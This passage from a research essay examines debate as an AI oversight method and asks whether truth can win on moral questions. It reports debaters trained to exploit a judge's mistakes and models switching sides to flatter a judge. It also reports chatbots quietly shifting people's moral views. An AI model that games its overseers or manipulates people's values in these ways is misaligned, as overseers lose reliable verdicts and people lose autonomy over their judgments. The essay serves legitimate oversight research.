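$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

so the verdicts are no more informative than coin tosses. While this lasts, the debaters can only guess, and they will get half the questions wrong, although the judge's extra errors affected only a third of them.

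The damage can be much worse in harder cases. Let $d$ be the most mistakes the best fixed strategy might make if the judge always follows its own rules. Lechner and colleagues proved that for any $d$, there are learning problems where $k$ misjudged rounds can force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. They also found a strategy that makes at most $16dk$ mistakes on average, so the lower bound is right up to a constant factor.

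Ordinary learning is more forgiving. If the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, and $k$ of these answers are wrong, the number of mistakes need be only about

$$k + O(\sqrt{kL} + L)$$

where $L$ measures the difficulty of the problem much as $d$ does. If 1% of the answers it sees are wrong, its own error rate will eventually approach 1%. A learner who sees only verdicts on debates, with $d$ equal to 10, might have an error rate proportional to 10%, however long it trains.

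These are worst cases, and real training needn't be so fragile. The DeepMind judge made plenty of mistakes, but Alice still learned a good deal of mathematics from it. But training rewards debaters for exploiting a judge's mistakes, so a developer can't assume that those mistakes will be random or cancel out.

### Would cooperation work better?

Lechner and colleagues also constructed a problem where opposing debaters may get half of the questions wrong, no matter how long they continue, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The cooperating debaters can choose arguments that teach them something instead of arguments that win.

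In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had existing models cooperate on expert-level questions. When two models disagreed, they looked for the specific point that divided them, and either could change its position. Weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates in which neither model could concede.

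This difference is large, but the models were not trained to win. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is dishonest. If a cooperating pair were trained on the judge's approval, both models would also be rewarded for fooling the judge, which is why Irving and colleagues kept the debaters opposed.

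### Finding the problem without an answer key

Every experiment in this section used questions with answer keys, in mathematics, programming, logic, reading comprehension or other expert subjects. The DeepMind team did not use the key in debate training, but needed it to discover that unlimited critiques had ruined Alice's accuracy and that shorter ones had not. The judge's verdicts alone would have misled the team, because when Alice argued alone, the judge favoured her more as her answers got worse.

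For questions without an answer key, the team suggests training smaller models and using a more powerful model's judgments in place of correct answers. This could reveal tricks that fool only the smaller judge. But if both judges make the same mistake, a debater could learn to exploit it while every measurement appeared to improve.

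## What could a truth advantage be on a moral question?

A researcher with an answer key can at least tell when a debate has reached the wrong answer. Moral questions have no answer key, and people disagree about what one would contain. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018, when they called for experiments on moral questions where the judge starts out biased.

On factual questions, an honest debater's hope of winning depends on three conditions. The disputed claim must split into checkable parts, anyone defending a false claim must end up defending at least one false part, and the judge must recognise that part as false when the debate reaches it. A hospital's choice between two patients is a good test of whether these conditions can also hold for moral questions.

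### One ventilator, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left and two patients who need it, a woman of 35 and a man of 70. Alice says that the younger patient should get it. Bob says that the hospital should draw lots. Alice argues:

1. Either patient will die without the ventilator.
2. Nobody can get a second one in time.
3. Each patient has a 60% chance of surviving with it.
4. A survivor could expect about 45 more years of life if it is the woman, and 12 if it is the man.
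5. When a hospital can save only one of two people, it should choose the one who stands to gain more years of life.
6. So the younger patient should get the ventilator.

The first four claims are factual, and debate can help with them as it does with other facts. On Alice's figures, the ventilator would give the woman 27 years on average and the man about 7. But suppose the medical records show that her chance of surviving is 10% and his is 80%. She would then gain 4.5 years on average and he would gain 9.6. Alice's own principle would favour the older patient, so Bob could refute her argument without saying anything about ethics.

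The fifth claim is harder. Alice might defend it by saying that death is bad because it takes away the life a person would have had, so losing 45 years is worse than losing 12. Bob can ask why a bigger loss gives somebody a stronger claim to be rescued. Alice may have a further reason, but eventually she will have to say that it just seems right, and the judge will either agree or not.

Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin flip the judge will never see, because the judge has nothing to check. A claim about fairness gives judges a little more to check, since they can consult their own intuitions. But a judge who does this learns only how the claim seems to them, whereas everyone who correctly checks whether 15 is prime gets the same answer.

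The judge also has to weigh different considerations against each other. Alice's case rests on years of life and Bob's on equal treatment. A longer debate might add that the older patient arrived first, or that the younger one has small children. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise all the considerations and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work perfectly if the considerations could simply be added together, but weren't sure about other cases.

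*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper that Irving co-wrote, warns that debate may not work on tasks whose results are hard to check, because debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Moral intuitions are probably correlated. If a judge reacts the same way to ten similar cases about old people, a single prejudice could explain all ten reactions. An argument that relied on them might be mistaken for a stable decomposition.

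### Rejecting a premise instead

If Alice's conclusion is false and her reasoning is valid, at least one of her premises must be false, just as in mathematics. Bob's best attack on the fifth premise is probably a counterexample. Suppose both patients are 35, but one has a disability that will shorten her life by ten years. Alice's principle implies that the hospital should save the other patient, which many people would find unfair. A judge who finds it unfair can't also accept the principle.

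Bob has exposed a contradiction, but logic doesn't determine how to resolve it. The judge can give up the principle, or keep it and decide that the choice isn't unfair after all. Philosophers often say that one person's *modus ponens* is another's *modus tollens*. If P implies Q, someone who is sure of P will conclude Q, while someone who is sure that Q is false will reject P.

Alice could also amend her principle to ignore differences that come from a disability. Or she could attack Bob's principle in the same way. If hospitals should always draw lots, they should do so even when one of the patients will die within a month whatever happens.

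Small differences between judges can then decide the debate. Let $p$ be a judge's confidence in Alice's principle, and $q$ the same judge's confidence that it would be unfair to pass over the disabled patient. Suppose the judge treated these as independent before noticing that they can't both be true. The judge's confidence in the principle should then become

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

A judge who starts out 90% sure of the principle and 80% sure of the unfairness ends up 64% sure of the principle. A second judge, who starts with those two figures swapped, ends up 29% sure of it. Both heard the same debate and made no mistakes in reasoning, but they now disagree about which patient to save.

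If two factual claims conflicted like this, somebody could try to check one of them. Even with an obfuscated argument, where Bob can't find the false step, the judge could recognise it if Bob did. Here Bob has found the step he objects to, but the judge may still have no way to tell whether it is false.

### When one person can convince a group

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished between intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and judgmental tasks, which don't. *Group deliberation* describes an intellective task from his research in which people had to work out a hidden rule about playing cards, such as that only eights count. This task is intellective because a proposed rule can be checked against the cards.

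*The more the merrier?* explains why the difference matters. On a highly demonstrable problem, people who couldn't find the answer themselves will probably recognise it when somebody else proposes it. A single member who knows the answer can therefore convince the whole group, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". On a less demonstrable problem, the others may not recognise the right answer, so the majority may never adopt it.

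The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the A alone or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

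*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports that about 9% of people solved this task alone in one study, compared with 70% in groups. Two other studies found 9% against 50% and 20% against 63%. The first result is too large to come only from members who already knew the answer. If each person has an independent 9% chance of knowing it, a group of $n$ people includes at least one who does with probability

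$$1 - 0.91^n$$

which doesn't reach 70% until the group has 13 members. In smaller groups, some people must have worked out the answer together.

These groups were cooperating, so the results show that people can recognise a good argument, not that they can resist someone paid to defend the wrong cards. Laughlin (2011) similarly limits his claim to cooperative groups, which he writes solve a wide range of problems better than individuals do. His book, *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, concentrates on problems with demonstrable answers.

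Persuasion may also work differently when an answer isn't demonstrable. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* reports that on problems where truth wins, the strength of a person's argument predicts whether they will persuade the majority, but their confidence doesn't. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* predicts that confidence matters most on judgmental tasks, where arguments are hard to put into words. That would be bad for an honest debater on a moral question, because a liar can sound confident too.

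But a moral question isn't always a judgmental task. Truth wins when people share concepts that let them prove an answer right or wrong. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee has already agreed to save as many years of life as possible. One member who notices a mistake in the survival figures can then convince everybody else, but might persuade nobody if the committee hadn't agreed on a principle. How demonstrable an answer is depends partly on what the group already accepts, and a debater can't make the judge accept a principle just by pointing out that it leads to an answer.

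### If there is a moral truth

Some philosophers think that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone believes. On this view, the ventilator question has a right answer in the same sense as a physics question does, and a truth advantage would mean the same thing for both. The side with the right answer never needs to defend a contradiction, because two true claims can't contradict each other. It also benefits when the other side has relied on a factual mistake.

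Counterexamples would help too, if the judge's intuitions tend to be right. Suppose they are right about a share $r$ of cases, and a false principle gives the wrong verdict in a share $w$ of them. If the judge's mistakes are equally common in all kinds of case, the true principle will clash with the judge's intuitions in $1-r$ of cases, and the false one will clash with them more often by

$$w(2r-1)$$

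If $r$ is 70% and $w$ is 20%, the true principle clashes with the judge's intuitions in 30% of cases and the false one in 38%. This gives the truth a small advantage, which a liar could easily hide if they could choose which cases to discuss.

The advantage disappears if $r$ is 50%, and below that the false principle looks better. Dale and Saad discuss one reason to worry about this in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Debunking arguments hold that evolution gave people moral feelings that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those feelings were accurate. If so, people might be systematically wrong about some questions, such as how much they owe to strangers. Nobody can measure $r$, because that would take an independent way of knowing what is right.

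Irving and Askell don't take a position on whether this kind of moral truth exists. They say that, either way, it isn't yet available as a target for training AI.

### If the judge's own reflection decides

Irving and Askell aim for the answer people would give if they had help avoiding their biases, all the knowledge in the world and as much time to think as they liked. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. On this reading, the judge's intuitions are the starting point, and a debater is right if the judge would agree after reflecting under those conditions.

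Debate could bring a judge closer to that point. Suppose the judge favours the younger patient mainly because of an unnoticed dislike of old people. If Bob points this out, the judge may stop relying on it. Irving and Askell suggest a way to test for such effects, based on an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to employers. Some résumés had white-sounding names and others had African American-sounding names, and the name significantly changed the chance of a response. In a debate, an argument for rejecting somebody because of their name might strike the judge as obviously racist.

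A researcher can run this test without knowing who should get the job, because most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. The researcher could also swap the names of the two hospital patients and see whether the verdict changed. This could catch a judge using a bad reason, but it couldn't show which patient to save.

Irving and Askell also describe how debate could make a bias worse. Debaters who want to win will say whatever persuades the judge, so a judge who welcomes prejudiced arguments will hear more of them. Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier that would improve the verdicts of good judges and worsen those of bad ones.

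Reflection may also not lead to a single conclusion. Suppose a judge accepts every plausible claim unless it conflicts with one they have already accepted. If Alice speaks first, the judge accepts her principle and later dismisses the feeling about the disabled patient as a bias. If Bob speaks first, the judge accepts that it would be unfair to pass over the disabled patient, and then has to reject Alice's principle. The judge hears the same arguments and ends up with consistent views either way, but sides with whoever spoke first.

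A perfect Bayesian reasoner would reach the same conclusion after hearing two arguments in either order, as long as hearing one didn't change how it weighed the next. Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, doubts that human reasoning works like that. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he suggests that past arguments change how people propose and evaluate new ones. He thinks it would be very hard to train a model to copy this effect, because nobody can observe it directly.

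If the order of the arguments matters, both answers are conclusions that the judge could reach after ideal reflection, so neither has an advantage from being correct, and whoever controls the order has the advantage. Asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues proposed, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge's opinion settles with either order. Researchers would need to give the same arguments to different judges in different orders. If nearly all the judges reached the same conclusion, that would be good evidence that it depended on the arguments rather than the order.

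Fixing the order wouldn't remove all of a debater's influence. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win honestly and still choose what else the judge learns. Buhl and colleagues concede that debate might not catch statements that are true but subtly misleading.

### If informed people have to agree

"Correct" could also mean what people would agree on if they knew the relevant facts. This reading is the easiest to test, because researchers could give a large group accurate information and plenty of time, record what they decide, and use that as the answer key for debates before other judges.

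An honest debater could expect to do well on moral questions where informed people agree. Hardly anyone thinks a hospital should give its last ventilator to whichever patient bribes the doctor, so a debater who defended this would have to hide the bribe or lie about it, and the opponent could expose the deception. The advantage comes from values the judge shares with most people and facts the judge can check.

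The advantage disappears where informed people disagree. If 55% of them would save the younger patient and 45% would draw lots, neither Alice nor Bob is defending an agreed answer, and the verdict will depend on who is judging. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements like this, between individuals and between cultures, to survive even ideal reflection. They cite research by Graham and colleagues suggesting that people differ politically because they weigh the same basic moral considerations differently. Better information wouldn't necessarily change those weights.

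What people agree on can also vary from place to place. Irving and Askell give the example of a game in which one player invests money with another, who decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be the right thing to do in some communities but not in others.

People could also agree for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. Dai thinks morality is largely a status game, and that people rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their status. Informed people might then agree on an answer mainly because it is respectable. A debater who showed that an opposing view was embarrassing would gain an advantage, but someone who thinks moral truth is independent of opinion wouldn't call it a truth advantage.

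The most honest answer to a contested moral question may be that people disagree about it. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In their holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. In the ventilator debate, Alice could say that informed people disagree, and Bob would have to find a consideration that settles the matter for nearly all of them. The judge would have to demand good evidence of disagreement, or every debater could avoid losing by claiming that the question has no answer.

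### If consistency is enough

The least demanding reading is that a moral view is correct as long as it doesn't contradict itself. Under this reading, moral debate works most like factual debate. Suppose Alice says that age should never affect treatment, and later says that the younger patient should get the ventilator because she is young. Bob can quote both statements, and the judge can see the contradiction without any moral insight.

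But many different views are consistent. A hospital could always save the younger patient, always save the older one, or always draw lots. None of these policies contradicts itself, so we can't choose between them on consistency alone.

Finding contradictions also narrows the possibilities slowly. Ten separate yes-or-no moral questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers. If Bob proves that an answer to one question contradicts an answer to another, he rules out a quarter of the sets and leaves 768. He would need many more contradictions to get down to one set, and there might not be enough.

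Debaters can also escape a contradiction by adding an exception, as Alice did for disability. With enough exceptions, she can make almost any verdict consistent with her principle. The judge might reasonably prefer a simpler principle, but not on grounds of consistency. A careful sophist could even do better than an honest person who hasn't thought their views through, because the sophist can prepare a consistent position without believing it.

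### Can a philosophical debate end?

More broadly, Dai thinks philosophy may never reach the point where a judge can safely decide. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics. A proof can settle a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a few more rounds to find and fix mistakes, but possibly no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical dispute.

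He compares philosophy to a computer program that can change its answer after printing it. The program solves a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it again, but somebody watching can't tell whether the latest answer is final. Similarly, the disability example might persuade the judge today, but somebody might think of a convincing reply next year.

This makes an opponent's silence weaker evidence. If Bob has no reply to Alice's moral principle, that may be because nobody has thought of one yet.

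Dai had raised another worry in a 2018 online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, which was that short debates would favour answers that debaters can defend with short arguments. Irving accepted this but said that it could equally be a bias towards answers "that we can be confident of". He thought the important question was whether debate would give misleading answers where short arguments are not enough, or just less precise ones, such as "I don't know".

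Dai also worried about cases that combine many weak considerations, as moral arguments often do. Even if Alice is honest and well calibrated, she will be overconfident about some of them, and Bob can spend all his time attacking the worst of these. To defend herself, she would have to show that she had reasoned as well as anyone could in the time available, and the judge would need some idea of what good reasoning is. Paul Christiano, one of Irving's co-authors, was fairly optimistic that some change to the rules could fix the problem. It seems harder to fix in ethics, where people also disagree about what good reasoning looks like.

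In 2025, in response to the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, Dai said that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. He also worried that debaters would lead judges to questions unlike any they had considered before, and that the judges might give confused answers or need a long time to think.

Irving broadly agreed with these concerns but thought they were less likely to be decisive. One response is to assume that people are usually right about familiar kinds of question, and look for rules that make a debate report uncertainty when it has moved too far from those questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) develops this idea, aiming for a procedure that remains safe even if some human judgments are systematically wrong.

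Irving also compared imperfect philosophical theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but still useful. Dai objected that people can see such theories fail on some questions, but can't say exactly where to trust them. Irving answered that physicists knew the range of conditions in which they had tested Newton's theory, and saw signs of its limits long before they had a replacement. Similarly, a debater might be able to convince a judge that a moral theory is unreliable in some area, even if the judge couldn't follow the argument for a better one. For example, most people might accept Alice's principle when one patient would live for decades and the other for a month, but not when the difference comes from a disability. Dai replied that the situation in decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices, is far more confusing than this.

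Another participant thought Dai was combining two different problems. Some questions, in technical subjects as well as in philosophy, have an answer that takes a great deal of work to find. Others, including ethical ones, have no ground truth, so people just have to deliberate and decide what they want. The participant agreed that choosing a bad way to deliberate could be disastrous, but didn't think this had anything to do with whether debate works.

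That is a fair way to divide up the research, but Dai's worry remains. If ethics has no ground truth, the verdict can't be true in the way a verdict about survival rates can, and somebody still has to decide whether to rely on reflection, agreement or consistency. Dai later commented that humanity seems to need a breakthrough in understanding how to deliberate about values, one convincing enough that everyone eventually accepts it.

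Irving and Askell are more hopeful, because they think an AI system can usually respond to moral uncertainty by waiting, or by doing something that is reasonable whichever side is right. They acknowledge that this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. The hospital can't wait either, because each patient will die without the ventilator. Alice and Bob can at least agree that one of the patients should get it. But drawing lots isn't a neutral way to choose, because that is the answer Bob has been defending.

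## What do experiments with moral arguments show?

Without an answer key, researchers can't measure how often moral debates end with the right answer, but they can record who wins and how much an argument changes people's views. Models have debated moral questions in front of other models, and several teams have used a model to change people's moral judgments. Nobody seems to have had people judge moral debates between models. An October 2026 review of debate experiments by Carro and colleagues lists only one on subjective questions, their own from a year earlier, and its judge was a model.

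### Arguing for what you believe

In that earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues started with 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, and the rest were contested questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times, then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another, with three turns each of about 200 words, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

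Earlier experimenters counted a debater as lying if it defended the wrong answer, whatever it believed. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debater does worse when it argues against its own view. All four models did, both in debate and as consultants with no opponent. The researchers take these results as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

But a sincere debater can be wrong. Suppose a model believes that hospitals should always save the younger patient, and argues better for this than for drawing lots. It would do so even if the belief were false, and its sincerity would then help the wrong side. Sincerity helps the truth only if debaters' moral beliefs tend to be true, which nobody can check.

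The winning debaters may not have won because they were sincere. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them went to the same side, whichever models were arguing. With 24 coin tosses, the more common result would average about 58%. The figure was 85.9% when the debaters took turns and 77.7% in consultancies.

A verdict could be this stable because one side has better arguments, which persuade the judge no matter who presents them, or because the judge had a view from the start and kept it. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. They didn't measure those beliefs, but they suggest doing so in future work.

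If the judge mostly votes for its own view, sincere debaters could win without arguing any better. The judge and the debaters probably learned from much of the same text, so they may often agree. Suppose two debaters share a view, and one of them has to argue against it. Let $m$ be the chance that the judge also holds the view, and $c$ the chance that the judge votes for whatever it already believed. The debater arguing sincerely then wins with probability

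$$mc + (1-m)(1-c)$$

If $m$ is 80% and $c$ is 85%, this comes to 71%, although nothing in the calculation depends on how well anyone argued.

This might also explain an odd result. Another model, GPT-5, compared arguments that the same debater had written for each side of a question. It found the arguments against the debater's own view clearer and more relevant, and thought they cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues note that lying takes people more effort and can produce more elaborate stories, though they aren't sure that this applies to models. A simpler possibility is that the two judges had different tasks. GPT-5 rated single arguments, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose winners and may have voted for what it already believed, in which case the clearer argument could easily lose.

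### Telling the judge what the judge thinks

The researchers also described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, then let the model choose which side to defend. For example, when a model put duty above retribution, they told it that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

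This is a reason for caution about the equilibrium claim, which concerns debaters who choose their own answers. A debater who cares only about winning has a reason to agree with the judge. If both debaters flattered a mistaken judge on a factual question, an answer key would reveal it, but on a moral question, with no answer key, the same debate might look like a healthy consensus.

Factors other than the arguments also affected the outcome. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in every pairing but one. *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, by Liu, Song and colleagues, reports a separate set of debates about 131 dilemmas in personal relationships, in which models argued under invented identities that varied in traits such as age, country, social class and ideology. The identities affected both the models' starting positions and how the debates ended.

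The results are harder to interpret when the judge is a model. If "correct" means what people would accept after reflection, or what informed people would agree on, a model's verdict is at best a prediction of their judgment. The model may also share the debaters' moral blind spots because it was trained in a similar way. And people may not react as models do. In the debates about supersonic aircraft and other technologies, human judges became more accurate, but most model judges didn't.

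### One adviser, two directions

Nearly all the studies with people have used a single adviser. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is whatever makes people best off overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

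Each dilemma asked whether a harmful act was appropriate. In half of them the act would do more good than harm, so the two theories disagree. In the other half it would do too little good, so both theories reject it. This makes it possible to give each person two separate scores. Let $r_a$ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the theories agree, and $r_d$ the share when they disagree. The standard formulas for the utilitarian score $U$ and the deontological score $D$ are

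$$U = r_a - r_d \qquad\text{and}\qquad D = \frac{r_d}{1-U}$$

Someone who rejects nine acts in ten when the theories agree and six in ten when they disagree has a $U$ of 0.3 and a $D$ of about 0.86.

Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other score roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups were 0.90 standard deviations apart on the deontological score and 0.98 apart on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects, but people had discussed the same 20 dilemmas used to test them, so some may have just remembered what they had decided.

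A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives some reason to think more than memory was involved. After the dilemmas, participants considered 11 policies that the chatbots hadn't mentioned, including compulsory organ donation and gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, which in turn made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot. Every policy would have changed existing rules, and the researchers think deontological reasoning makes people wary of actively endorsing something that might be wrong. Their estimate assumes that the scores caused the policy views, which the experiment couldn't test directly.

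In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to push the same people's moral judgments in both directions. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated above 5 and stricter about acts they had rated below 5. For the other four acts, a chatbot discussed a harmless topic instead, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The table shows average ratings from the 26 people who were pushed in both directions and came back two weeks later.

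| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice one of them was trying to change their minds.

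Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something twice. This chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so some of the change could have happened without it. To check, Teng and colleagues looked separately at high and low ratings of the acts that nobody had discussed. These ratings hardly changed at first, so the immediate shifts do seem to come from the chatbot. But the high ratings fell over the next two weeks, so part of the later drop in the second row would probably have happened anyway.

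The chatbot was about three times as effective at pushing people towards strictness as towards leniency. But it was arguing about different acts in the two cases, since each person had judged some acts leniently and others harshly. The difference could therefore come from the acts rather than the direction of the argument, so it doesn't show that the stricter view is easier to defend because it is right.

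### How much do the reasons matter?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people about two versions. In one, a person can pull a switch to send the trolley down another track, where it will kill one man. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge. After each participant answered, the researchers showed them a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against that answer. About 32% then reversed their answers in the switch version and 37% in the footbridge version.

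Nobody in the study heard a counterargument from a person, so the result can't show that AI is especially persuasive. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing an argument, and some people would presumably have changed their minds anyway. People who had found a question difficult were more likely to reverse their answer, while general trust in AI made no clear difference. Tamura and colleagues avoid calling the reversals gullible because they can't tell whether the new judgments were better or worse.

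*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) compared AI with a human adviser on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the $200 already agreed or to somebody online for $300. GPT-4o wrote advice for both the generous and the selfish choice, and the researchers told some participants that a philosopher had written it. People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read the generous advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher made no significant difference.

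They next varied the reasons in an experiment with 663 people, in which a chatbot always recommended the selfish choice. It gave some participants good reasons, others a neutral summary of the dilemma instead of reasons, and the rest absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. The absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether moral advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does.

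That is awkward for debate, which is supposed to persuade judges with reasons. If a moral judge responds mainly to the recommendation itself, two opposite recommendations might cancel out and leave the judge's original view unchanged. Or an opponent might prompt the judge to examine the reasons more closely by pointing out bad ones. Experiments with one adviser can't show which of these would happen.

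### From a push to a contest

Suppose a chatbot can move people ten points towards giving a ventilator to the younger of two patients, or ten points towards drawing lots instead. If the question has one right answer, at least one of those shifts is away from it, so people being moved by an argument is no evidence that its conclusion is true. This doesn't follow if the right answer for each person depends on their own reflection, because two people could then be right to move in opposite directions.

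Each score reported by Lyu and colleagues combines many dilemmas, so the deontological chatbot might have improved people's answers to some dilemmas and the utilitarian one their answers to others. Both chatbots could be right except where they argued for opposite answers to the same dilemma.

Equal shifts also don't mean that a debate would be a draw. Bob might have a devastating reply to Alice's case while she has none to his, and his reply wouldn't come up if each of them spoke alone. Similarly, on factual questions, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories, but a later correction left people more sceptical than they had been at the start. Unequal shifts can mislead too, because the more persuasive speech may be easier to rebut.

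These studies are more directly relevant to consultancy. People seem willing to follow competent moral advice whichever side it takes, so a developer who trained a model on people's approval of its moral advice couldn't expect that approval to favour either side for good reasons.

Someone would have to run a debate on a moral question to find out how well debate works there. Rahman and colleagues have already run debates with judges who hold opposing views about COVID-19, and had the judges explain their final answers in writing. Researchers could use the same procedure with people who disagree about the ventilator to see which side lost supporters and what reasons they gave for leaving, but they would still need a standard for scoring the verdicts.

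### Substitutes for a moral answer key

One option is to plant a contradiction. Researchers could have Alice contradict herself about whether age should affect treatment. They know that her case contains an error, even though they don't know who should get the ventilator. They could then run the debate again with a contradiction in Bob's case instead. If Alice wins a share $w_A$ of debates when the error is hers and $w_B$ when it is Bob's, the average penalty for an error is

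$$\frac{w_B - w_A}{2}$$

Suppose a debater wins 55% of debates with no planted error, 35% when the error is in her case and 75% when it is in her opponent's. A planted error then lowers either side's win rate by 20 percentage points. This would be good evidence that debate exposes contradictions, but it wouldn't explain why she wins 55% of debates without planted errors. Her position might be true, or the judges might sympathize with her. A consistent but mistaken view would also pass a test for contradictions.

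The planted error has to be hard to find. People rejected the advice about sentient laptops without any help from an opponent, so errors that obvious would make almost any procedure look good. Researchers should check how often judges notice the error when they read Alice's case alone, and credit debate only with the improvement over that rate. Even then, a debater trained to win may hide contradictions more skilfully than a researcher can plant them.

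A second option is to plant a false fact, such as the wrong survival rate for one of the patients, so that researchers have an answer key for part of the debate. However, a false premise doesn't make the conclusion false. If Alice exaggerates the younger patient's chances, that patient might still have the better claim, and a judge who sides with Bob to punish the exaggeration could choose the wrong patient. Asking judges separately whether the figure is right and who should get the ventilator would help, but a judge who is excellent at catching false figures might still not know how to weigh years of life against equal treatment.

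Researchers could also look for agreement between separate panels of judges who hear different debaters argue about the same question. The panels might agree because they began with the same opinion, as Claude 3.5 Haiku may have agreed with itself. They would also have to judge without conferring. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus on factual questions, 53.8% of the judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority.

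A more informative experiment would recruit panels that start on opposite sides and test whether debate brings them together, though people can converge for bad reasons. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the gap between ratings of acts that people had judged harshly and acts they had judged leniently shrank from 4.3 points to 2.7 in a few minutes. This happened because the researchers had told the chatbot to push ratings towards the middle. A bias that both panels share could also bring them together.

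Finally, researchers could test for truth by seeing which verdicts last, but the moral studies count against this. The rationale is that the effect of a trick should fade sooner than the effect of a good reason, and the effect of AI models on political opinions did mostly fade within months. But the two chatbots that Lyu and colleagues built taught conflicting principles, and two weeks later people still leaned towards whichever principle they had heard. The deontological shift had faded significantly by then and the utilitarian one hadn't. This is only weak evidence that the utilitarian shift lasts longer, and it isn't evidence that utilitarianism is true. People may stick to a moral judgment because they remember giving it or dislike changing their minds, whether or not it was right.
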